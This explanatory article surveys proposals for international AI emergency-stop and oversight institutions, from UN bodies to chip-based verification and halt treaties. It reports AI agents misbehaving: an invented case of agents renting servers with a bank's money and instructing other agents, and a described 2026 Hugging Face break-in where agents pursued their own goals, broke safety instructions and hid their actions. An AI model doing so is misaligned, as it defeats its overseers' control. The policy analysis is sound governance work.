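# International failsafe institutions for AI, and whether they can be built before a serious incident

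## What is a failsafe arrangement, and what would one for AI be?

A failsafe arrangement is a set of rules, people and equipment prepared in advance so that a failure leads to a safe state by default. An international failsafe institution for artificial intelligence (AI) would watch the most capable AI systems for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and slow or stop their development or use before an accident became a disaster. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such bodies since at least 2023. As of December 2026, no such body has the power to stop the development or use of an AI system.

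The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of these systems. They train each one by running a program over huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips until it performs well. Engineers measure the processing power this takes, called compute, in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Regulators are interested in compute because the chips are expensive and sit in large data centres, where an inspector could find them. Some proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which special rules apply.

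Much of the worry is about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a strict definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible".

Several governments have set up AI security institutes (some call them AI safety institutes), which test frontier systems for dangers. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that the institutes' agreements with developers give them access that other public bodies lack. The institutes mostly research and advise, and the paper recommends also giving them a formal role in crises.

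### The train brake

In the simplest kind of air brake, a locomotive pumps compressed air down a pipe to push the brakes on. If a hose bursts, the train has no brakes. George Westinghouse, who patented his first air brake in 1869, reversed this in a later design. Each car carries its own tank of compressed air, and pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. When the pressure falls, a valve on each car lets air out of the tank and the brakes close. The driver lowers the pressure to slow the train. The pressure also falls if a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, so the train stops even if nobody on board has noticed the fault.

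A failsafe protects against the failures its designers thought of, and this design still has weaknesses. The emergency valves respond to how fast the pressure falls, so a slow leak can empty the pipe without setting them off. A driver who brakes repeatedly on a long descent can also drain the tanks faster than the pipe refills them.

A kill switch differs from a failsafe because it works only if a person notices the danger, has the right to act and presses the button in time. An emergency stop for AI, meaning a prepared power to halt the training or use of AI systems quickly, is a kill switch unless someone also arranges for it to work unattended. Where stopping is itself dangerous, engineers prefer a backup, which takes over the job of the part that failed, as an aircraft's second engine does.

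Stopping is not always the safe state, even for machines. US shipping rules, as FindLaw reproduces them, define "failsafe" as an automatic return to a planned state "of least critical consequence". That state is closed for a burner valve but "as is" for a ship's propulsion speed, because a ship that loses power in a storm may be worse off than one that keeps going. A companion rule, eCFR's *§ 62.30-1 Failsafe*, requires a separate evaluation for each system or vessel.

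AI would need the same case-by-case work. Halting a training run delays the developer and costs it money, but harms few other people. Halting a model that banks and hospitals already depend on could harm many. Wilkinson and colleagues list a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers among the crises to fear, because it could bring down services from banking to food distribution. The better default for such a model may be to keep it running with fewer permissions.

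### Six parts

An international failsafe arrangement for AI has six parts, and a weakness in any one of them can disable the rest.

| Part | What it settles | In the train brake |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Who looks for danger, and with what access | A valve on each car responds to the pressure in the pipe |
| Trigger | Which event or measurement sets the arrangement in motion | A fall in pressure |
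| Authority to decide | Who may order a stop, and over whom | The driver, who can brake at any time |
| Action | What stops, and how completely | Air from each car's tank closes the brakes |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides | The brakes close anyway |
| Return to normal | Who restarts, and on what evidence | The driver refills the pipe, which can take ten minutes on a long train |

Other writers divide the work differently. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals written for the UK's 2023 AI summit, describes a global "kill switch" with three components: detection, alarm and response. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, response and recovery. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), China's Emergency Response Law starts earlier, with prevention and preparedness, followed by early warning, rescue and reconstruction.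 None of these lists includes the default as a separate element. Wilkinson and colleagues come closer by recommending national emergency powers that take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions.

An invented case shows why the default should be listed separately. Suppose a company in one country rents out a frontier model to customers in forty others as software agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Most of the agents run in data centres in a second country. One Saturday night, a bank in a third country finds that its agents have kept working after finishing their tasks. They are renting extra servers with the bank's money and leaving instructions for other customers' agents.

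The bank can see only its own accounts, while the developer could see the whole pattern. In general, private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. Monitoring therefore depends on a duty to share information. The bank reports to its national AI security institute, the developer hands over its logs, and a joint desk combines the report with the logs.

The desk then needs a trigger written down beforehand. It might be that one developer's agents rent servers without authorisation in three or more countries. AI companies have their own triggers. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But these triggers each work within a single company and cover one type of hazard. According to the same paper, they miss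 cases such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems and then fails to improve itself further. They could miss the Saturday-night agents in much the same way.

Authority is harder to arrange. The developer's government can give orders to the company, and the second country's government can give orders to the data centres, but the bank's government cannot give orders to either. Somebody would have to hold a power that all three governments had promised to respect, and would have to be available at any hour to use it.

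The action might be to suspend the agents' passwords and freeze the servers they rented, while hospitals keep a restricted version of the model. Gruetzemacher splits this stage into containment, which stops the spread, and "threat neutralization", which removes the cause. Lifting containment before removing the cause would let the spread resume, and a hostile system might have left dormant copies of itself on scattered devices.

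Suppose the officials in charge cannot agree, or one government suspects that a rival is tricking it. Without a default, the agents carry on until Monday, whereas a default would have the data centres freeze the rented servers after six hours unless somebody orders otherwise.

Automatic action does not suit every emergency. Gruetzemacher recommends it for accidents, which end once the link between the systems involved is broken, but favours steps that officials authorise one by one when an AI system is deliberately resisting its overseers, because such a system adapts to the measures used against it. The system could also learn a fixed default and plan around it.

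The last part of a failsafe arrangement covers the return to normal, including who restarts the servers, on what evidence, and who pays if the alarm was false. These terms affect whether anyone dares to act. The most severe measures in Gruetzemacher's scheme include shutting down electric power, which would kill many people, and leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that a country can survive one.

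Governments usually make promises of this kind by treaty, and a treaty takes effect in stages. Negotiators first agree on the text. A minister or ambassador then signs it, which shows that the country intends to join but does not normally bind it to the treaty's duties. The country agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which means giving formal consent under its own constitution, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, commonly once a certain number of countries have ratified it. This can be years after signature. A dormant treaty adds another condition. Governments draft or sign it in advance, but its main duties begin only when a stated event occurs.

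### What counts as a serious AI incident

In the broad sense, a serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm. The main official definitions exclude near misses.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, separates harm that has happened from harm that might. In its terms, as Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set them out, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, directly or indirectly. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

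- a death, or serious harm to people's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI disaster is a more severe category, a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The OECD lets each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious.

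Article 3(49) of the European Union's AI Act, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), has nearly the same list. Its bar is lower for rights, since it covers any infringement of the EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, serious or not. DLA Piper also reports that industry has broadly criticized many of the terms as vague. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance to make them more precise. According to another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), serious harm to health would include a condition that puts someone in hospital or prolongs a stay there.

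Freshfields points out that that draft applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's nearest category to frontier AI, must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and ten for a death, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

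Deadlines counted in days suit a regulator that wants to learn from an event, but they would come too late for the Saturday-night agents. The OECD's reporting scheme has the same limit. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, but *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) states that the scheme gives no specific guidance on preventive or corrective action. Reporting rules like these belong to watching, the first of the six parts.

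Writers on AI also use the term "warning shot" for an incident alarming enough to reveal a danger but too small to be the disaster itself. One candidate is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The closest official term is "near miss", which Perset and Aranda count as a hazard.

### Before which incident?

Whether governments can build a failsafe institution before a serious AI incident depends on what they count as serious. If one death is enough, they are too late, because an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The OECD's wording covers a death that the use of an AI system leads to, even indirectly.

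A disabled power grid is a higher threshold, but an odd one, because "serious and irreversible", read literally, might exclude a blackout that engineers repair within a day, however many people it hurts. Any deaths would then count under another heading. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* sets a still higher threshold, defining an AI catastrophe as one that kills or injures people, or destroys property, at least as severely as a major natural disaster.

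An uncontrolled AI system is hard to place on this ladder. If it has escaped its developers but harmed nobody yet, it counts as a hazard under the OECD's definitions and falls outside Article 3(49), although it may be the most dangerous of the three cases. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders could detect loss of control from public information, uses a scale with three levels. "Deviation" causes harm that people can contain easily. "Bounded" loss of control does severe damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent. Governments could wait until after a deviation to build an institution, and they would be better informed by then. They could also build one after a bounded loss of control, but only after severe damage. An institution built after a strict loss of control would be too late to help, so governments would have to build it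 beforehand.

### Three separate claims

People who argue about an international failsafe institution for AI often treat three separate claims as one: that the world needs it, that governments can build it early, and that only governments can build it. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Aviation rules improve after crashes and banking rules after financial crises, but some AI failures may be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from them. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, makes this argument in a July 2026 report described in Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026). If it is right, the world needs protection in advance, though not necessarily a new institution. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) think it more realistic to strengthen the weak collection of international institutions that already deal with AI. That could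 work well for monitoring, but it is less clear which of these institutions would order emergency action at short notice.

Miotti argues that AI advances too quickly for anyone to wait until the danger is imminent. This is a reason to build a failsafe early, but it doesn't show that anyone can. Wilkinson and colleagues take the danger seriously but doubt that early action is feasible. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China, among other obstacles, makes binding coordination close to impossible at present, and that durable international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone. They would prepare now for the political opening that a crisis might create, a plan they call second-best. Miotti could be right about the urgency and Wilkinson and colleagues about the politics, in which case a failsafe would be needed before it was politically feasible.

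One reason to think that only governments can do the job is that voluntary promises are weak. Under the company policies that Miotti examined, each company decided how much risk was acceptable, no outsider could enforce the policy, and a company could abandon it if a competitor seemed reckless. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* suggests that the commitments have since become firmer, but they are still the companies' own. Governments, however, lack much of the technical capacity and most of the data. In the invented emergency, the developer might be able to switch off its own agents within minutes without a treaty, but it could do nothing about a rival's agents that had started to behave the same way.

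## Which international AI bodies exist or have been proposed?

Three existing bodies come closest to an international failsafe institution for AI. The United Nations (UN) has a scientific panel and an annual conference, while nine countries and the European Union run a network of AI security institutes. They study and discuss the dangers of AI, but none has authority over a company or data centre.

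### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly, where every member country has a vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Their founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), excludes military AI from the work of both. The Panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government delegates, and no more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation. They publish one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, with shorter briefs when they see a need. The reports draw on existing research and must be "non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but cannot tell a government what to do about it. The resolution also gives the Panel no right to inspect a company or demand its records.

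The resolution also sets aside no new money. The UN Secretary-General provides staff "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations can add voluntary contributions, which the UN makes public. Neither body is permanent. The Assembly may decide at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, whether to continue them.

The Panel most closely resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments review its draft reports and approve the summaries. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. Tony Oweke, who earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the two in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that the AI panel reports faster and is more independent of governments. The tradeoff is that its briefs get less scientific scrutiny. Governments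 could not agree on detailed procedures for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies.

The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months' work. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the experts said governments face a dilemma because by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Panel published a brief on the incident two months later, on 21 September, which was quick for an international scientific body but far too slow to serve as an alarm. Researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The experts found that all three had come together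 in a real system, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the experts worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They did not predict a severe loss of control.

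The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs then write a summary. The first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. In the post's comparison of delegations' statements, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to rest on human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Many delegations asked for some coordination of rules, but they said very little about where governments might deal with a threat to peace or security. The recurring theme was access to AI technology.

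Secretary-General António Guterres also raised access in his opening speech and called for a global governance mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The next session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the closest the process comes to a negotiation.

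### The network of AI security institutes

National AI security institutes have worked together since 2024, originally as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, the group changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described it as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities, and announced that the UK would coordinate the group. The members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

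In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance. It advises outside testers on how to define the purpose of a test, draw out everything a model can do, and make results comparable, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is useful groundwork for a failsafe, because a trigger based on a test score would fail if testers in London and Seoul got different scores for the same model. However, the guidance does not cover what a government must do with an alarming result.

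The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have promised each other little. In the network's original mission statement, they "intend" to prioritise their joint work in certain areas and "plan" to share the most relevant results "as appropriate". AISI's account mentions no joint budget. The members are evidently concerned about money and staff, since the French institute's contribution in Seoul was a paper on what testers should do first when time, compute, access and expertise are limited.

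### What researchers have proposed

Most of the designs for new institutions date from 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed four models and gave the main weakness of each:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement on risks and opportunities. It would have little settled research to work from, and politics could distort its findings.
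- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. It would struggle to keep its standards current and to persuade countries to join.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would widen access to advanced AI, at the risk of spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones.
- An AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models, but might draw safety experts away from the companies that build those models.

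The UN Panel now does much of the Commission's job, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper with Ho, co-chairs the Panel. Ho and colleagues based their models on a list of eight functions that international bodies might perform. The list includes monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, but not raising an alarm or halting a system.

A wider survey found the same gap. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven types: scientific consensus, political consensus, coordination of regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and the sharing of benefits. Proposals for enforcement were especially common, but there were few for emergency response. Those few included a "Global Foresight Observatory" to help governments prepare for new technology and a "Geotechnology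 Stability Board", which would coordinate national regulators and might block uploads of highly dangerous models. Maas and Villalobos thought designers could learn from existing alarms, such as the World Health Organization's declarations of international health emergencies and a 1986 convention under which countries notify each other of nuclear accidents. They also reported a serious concern that such bodies may be too slow to coordinate a response once a dangerous system is in use.

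The enforcement proposals in the survey have stronger powers, and several include a part of a failsafe that the others lack. Wilson's 2013 treaty proposal has a trigger, which would require member countries to regulate or temporarily ban a line of research if a body of experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" about it. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a watchdog with legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Gutierrez's design covers part of the return to normal, because developers could contest its secretariat's "red notices" about dangerous systems before an arbitration board. The notices are modelled on Interpol's alerts for wanted people. Some proposals go further, such as Miotti's MAGIC plan, which would give a single international laboratory a monopoly on the most advanced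 AI. None of these proposals, as Maas and Villalobos describe them, covers all six parts of a failsafe.

A framework convention would start more modestly. Countries first agree on general aims and a place to meet, then add binding rules in later agreements called protocols, as they did for climate change. Whitfield's version for AI, also in the survey, would pair the convention with a first protocol, a scientific panel and an inspectorate for military AI. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has also proposed a framework convention. This route makes it easier for governments to join at the start because it postpones the provisions they are most likely to fight over, which would almost certainly include an emergency stop.

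### Using trade and chips as leverage

Two of the more detailed designs try to solve the problem of making countries comply, which most of the others leave open.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or AI projects. Its officials would check whether a country's own regulator met agreed minimum standards. Member countries would ban imports of any goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips. The model comes partly from aviation and shipping, where international organisations set standards and national authorities apply them.

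Sanctions usually fail because punishment is costly and each country would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import ban a condition of certification, after some lead time. Each member would already have the ban in its own law, so punishment would follow unless members acted together to prevent it. This would be slow, however. Losing export markets might persuade a government to fix its regulator within a year, but it would not freeze a server within hours. For quick action, the design relies on national regulators, who would deal directly with local companies. It also leaves out AI that states build for their militaries or intelligence services.

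Belfield (2024) proposed four linked institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under national law, governments would require companies to assess the risks before a very large training run, secure the model against theft, accept audits of their data centres and pass independent tests before release. Regulators would halt runs that broke the rules. An International AI Agency would align the national rules and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of the most advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's checks, though they could regain access by complying. Finally, the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together in secure facilities.

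Of these designs, the chips agreement comes closest to including a physical failsafe. One option is a small processor on each chip that needs a regularly renewed digital certificate, without which the chip slows down or stops. Another would prevent a training run from starting until several parties had approved it, giving each a veto. Belfield intends these features mainly to make smuggled chips useless, and expects them to take years to develop. Using them as an emergency stop would again raise the question of which state is safe, because a lapsed certificate could shut down a hospital's AI system as easily as it could shut down a rogue agent.

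China would probably be outside this arrangement. Belfield considers including it because a common forum would make it harder for either side to undercut the other on safety. He concludes that general hostility, Chinese objections to US chip export controls and fears of espionage make an agency of US allies more likely. Such an agency could restrain its own members and withhold their chips from others, but could not order a Chinese data centre to halt.

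### The proposals of 2026

The opening of the Geneva meeting prompted a new call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, made by Chesterman and Hall (2026) in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. The agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their regulators and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN advisory body that studied AI governance from 2023, argue that Britain, France, India, Japan, the Gulf states and other middle powers could begin without a universal treaty, working with scientific institutions and willing companies. The United States and China could join later.

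This is a realistic way to start an agency, but it limits the agency's power. Most frontier developers are in the two countries that might not join, and even in member countries the agency would not license every model. It could have warned governments about the Hugging Face break-in if OpenAI or an American agency had told it in time, but it would have no means of ending a crisis.

Chesterman and Hall were partly answering Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called in the Financial Times on 2 July 2026 for a "simple framework" with a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. They thought this better than leaving each country to improvise, but objected that Altman had left out the UN, where every country has a seat. A US-led forum would at least include the government with legal power over most frontier companies. Altman had earlier proposed a stronger body. In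 May 2023, he and two OpenAI colleagues called for an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, cite the control of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedents. They argue that governments must now do the same for AI. Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders that in 2023 urged countries to have the UN's legal experts draft a treaty for an International AI Safety Agency.

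### Scored against the six parts

The table scores the main bodies and designs against the six parts of a failsafe arrangement. "Partly" means that a design includes a power only as an option or for a purpose other than emergencies, or that only some proposals of a type include the part.

| Body or design | Watching | Trigger | Authority to decide | Action | Default | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
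| UN Panel | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Network of institutes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ho and colleagues: Commission on Frontier AI | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ho and colleagues: Advanced AI Governance Organization | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Ho and colleagues: Frontier AI Collaborative and AI Safety Project | No | No | No | No | No | No |
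| Maas and Villalobos: emergency response | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Maas and Villalobos: enforcement | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Maas and Villalobos: the other five types | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Trager and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Belfield | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Chesterman and Hall | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

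Ten of the twelve rows include at least some watching. Only four have any kind of trigger, and none of those triggers is written for an emergency that unfolds in hours. The default column has only two entries, both from designs that use trade to enforce everyday rules.

Designers leave triggers out when they want governments to join soon. A trigger commits a government to act at a time it cannot foresee, perhaps against its own companies, whereas it gives up nothing by accepting a report from a panel of scientists.

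### How good is the nuclear comparison?

Many of these proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets standards for nuclear safeguards, monitors and inspects nuclear sites, and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Belfield notes that by mid-2023 Guterres, the Pope and several AI companies and academics had suggested a similar body for AI. The comparison is attractive because the IAEA has made intrusive inspection normal. It has 178 member countries, and its inspectors visit power plants and interview scientists.

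The agency's inspections depend on the physical nature of uranium and plutonium. A country declares how much it has and where, and inspectors compare the records with the material on site, so any shortfall has to be explained. Making bomb fuel also takes large, specialised plants. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. Inspecting the file would also reveal little about what the model can do, because developers often discover this only after they have trained or released it.

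Belfield agrees that a finished model is intangible, but he proposes counting chips because training a frontier model takes a huge, visible industrial plant. In 2024 he projected that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, run on tens of millions of chips, and draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Chip makers are also easier to monitor than makers of nuclear equipment, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A basic register of advanced chips would need reports from just six companies.

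Chips also allow forms of verification (checking that the other parties to an agreement comply) that do not expose trade secrets. An auditor could send a coded puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor would learn this without seeing the work itself. A chip's reply time also puts an upper limit on how far away it can be, which helps to catch smuggling. Advanced chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a country cannot stockpile them for long.

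This method is better at tracking how companies build models than what happens to the models afterwards. Trager and colleagues point out that running a finished system takes relatively little computing power, so firms in many countries can use even the most advanced ones once they have access. An inspectorate that counted chips might notice an undeclared training run months ahead, but it would help less when agents from a lawful, fully declared model started to misbehave, as in the invented Saturday-night case.

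Progress in algorithms also makes the count less reliable. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in two years and 10^24 in four. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall this way, so nuclear inspectors don't have the same problem. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Belfield treats as the emerging standard, would cover the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but miss those who followed. He expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it affects only a few companies, which would leave more of the later developers uncovered. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his institutions.

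Other critics object to the analogy on political grounds, and Maas and Villalobos collect several of their arguments. Drexel and Depp think such close oversight would be prohibitively hard to negotiate, even if it worked technically. Sepasspour and Law note that the IAEA took decades to acquire its present powers, which may be too slow for AI. Howard fears that central control over frontier AI would entrench the leading companies. Stewart would instead copy the IAEA's advisory missions, which review how well a country protects its nuclear material. That would be easier to accept, but it would add another adviser to a field that already has several.

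A further objection is that governments agreed about the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA but do not yet agree about AI. Belfield replied in 2024 that governments already shared many security concerns and that tests of new models would settle more of the question. Those tests have since produced plenty of evidence, but the statements in Geneva in July 2026 showed little common ground on security. They did show a common interest in access, which could support a bargain like the IAEA's. The IAEA helps countries benefit from nuclear technology while checking that they do not misuse that help. An AI agency could likewise offer chips, training and models in return for inspection.

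An AI agency modeled on the IAEA could not shut down a dangerous system on its own authority. Trager and colleagues explain that when IAEA inspectors find a violation, the agency refers it to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to act. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either can veto a decision. The AI agency could report a dangerous system in California or Beijing, but the government with the most to lose from a shutdown could veto it.

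## How would an international emergency stop work?

An AI system stops when someone switches off its chips or when the company that runs it cuts off its users. An international stop also needs someone with the right to order it across borders and a way for each country to check that the others have obeyed.

The most detailed designs are a single multinational laboratory, a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task), and a system of limits built into AI chips. All three apply mainly to training and much less to inference, the everyday running of a finished model.

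### MAGIC: one laboratory and a moratorium elsewhere

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a highly secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to train models with more than a set amount of compute. Member countries would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above that limit.

Miotti sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. He also wants a lower "danger threshold", above which a company would have to convince a MAGIC-certified regulator that its model was safe before training it. He concedes that AI experts do not yet know how to show this. Until they do, a strict regulator would have to refuse every model between the danger threshold and the limit.

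An emergency stop would consist mostly of phone calls in which officials who saw a grave danger told the developer or the cloud company to stop a training run or withdraw a model. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, published by ControlAI, the campaign group where Miotti works, describes the switch as more a set of procedures than a physical device. In the international version, a leader with evidence that one system was catastrophically dangerous would warn other leaders, and they would all shut down any system trained with nearly as much compute. Leaders could agree on that rule quickly, but it is crude, because it would shut down harmless models trained with similar compute and miss a smaller model with the same dangerous ability.

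Both proposals include regular drills. Miotti suggests that every few months a government simulate an emergency, such as a new trick that lets ChatGPT users carry out serious cyberattacks, and get OpenAI to withdraw the product for a few minutes. ControlAI proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and punishing companies that do not comply. The drills would show how long a stop takes and which hospitals or banks could not cope with it.

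The plan is weakest on who would order a stop. MAGIC would set the thresholds, but Miotti gives the emergency power to "world leaders" in one passage and to regulators in another, and includes no voting rule or procedure for resolving disagreements. The mechanism is a kill switch rather than a failsafe because it works only if somebody gives the order.

The checks would be light at first. Cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs, so Hausenloy and colleagues expect governments to need no new monitoring at home. Member countries would verify each other's enforcement and might later keep a directory of chips. Relying on cloud companies' records would work for developers that rent their computers, but Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside cloud company has records of those runs to share.

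### Would the laboratory stop itself?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence but oppose a joint laboratory. They give their reasons in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website. The technical one is that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, and gathering the world's experts in one institution would not supply the missing knowledge.

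Their other reason is how institutions behave. The laboratory's director would have to turn down thousands of research proposals over several decades, while the scientists promised great wealth and a cure for cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that a laboratory whose safety test had failed three times would go ahead on the fourth attempt, because another delay would be embarrassing. Chernobyl's operators had attempted a safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the disastrous one in 1986. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger that same year after three postponements in quick succession.

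The MAGIC proposal partly answers this objection. The laboratory would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it failed, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. A monopoly would also remove an excuse companies have today, that a less careful rival will get there first. Chernobyl and Challenger are famous because they ended badly, so they do not show how often managers call off an attempt in similar circumstances.

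Still, a written rule may not be enough, because MAGIC would both build the models and judge whether they were safe. A separate body with the power to refuse, and nothing to gain from a more capable model, would answer the objection better.

### The halt agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group whose staff have drafted a treaty with no joint laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text with commentary, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue for the treaty in a shorter conference paper of the same name. They would keep the halt in place until researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), which might take decades. One possible condition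 for lifting the halt is a globally monitored development project, so their disagreement with MAGIC's designers is partly about timing.

The United States and China would make the main decisions as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would set standards and coordinate inspections. The Council would appoint and could dismiss the Technical Body's Director-General. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

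The rules depend on how much compute a training run uses:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement bans training, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
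- For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP.

The last rule exists because developers have already published the weights of many powerful models. Nobody can recall those weights, but governments can try to prevent large modifications to them.

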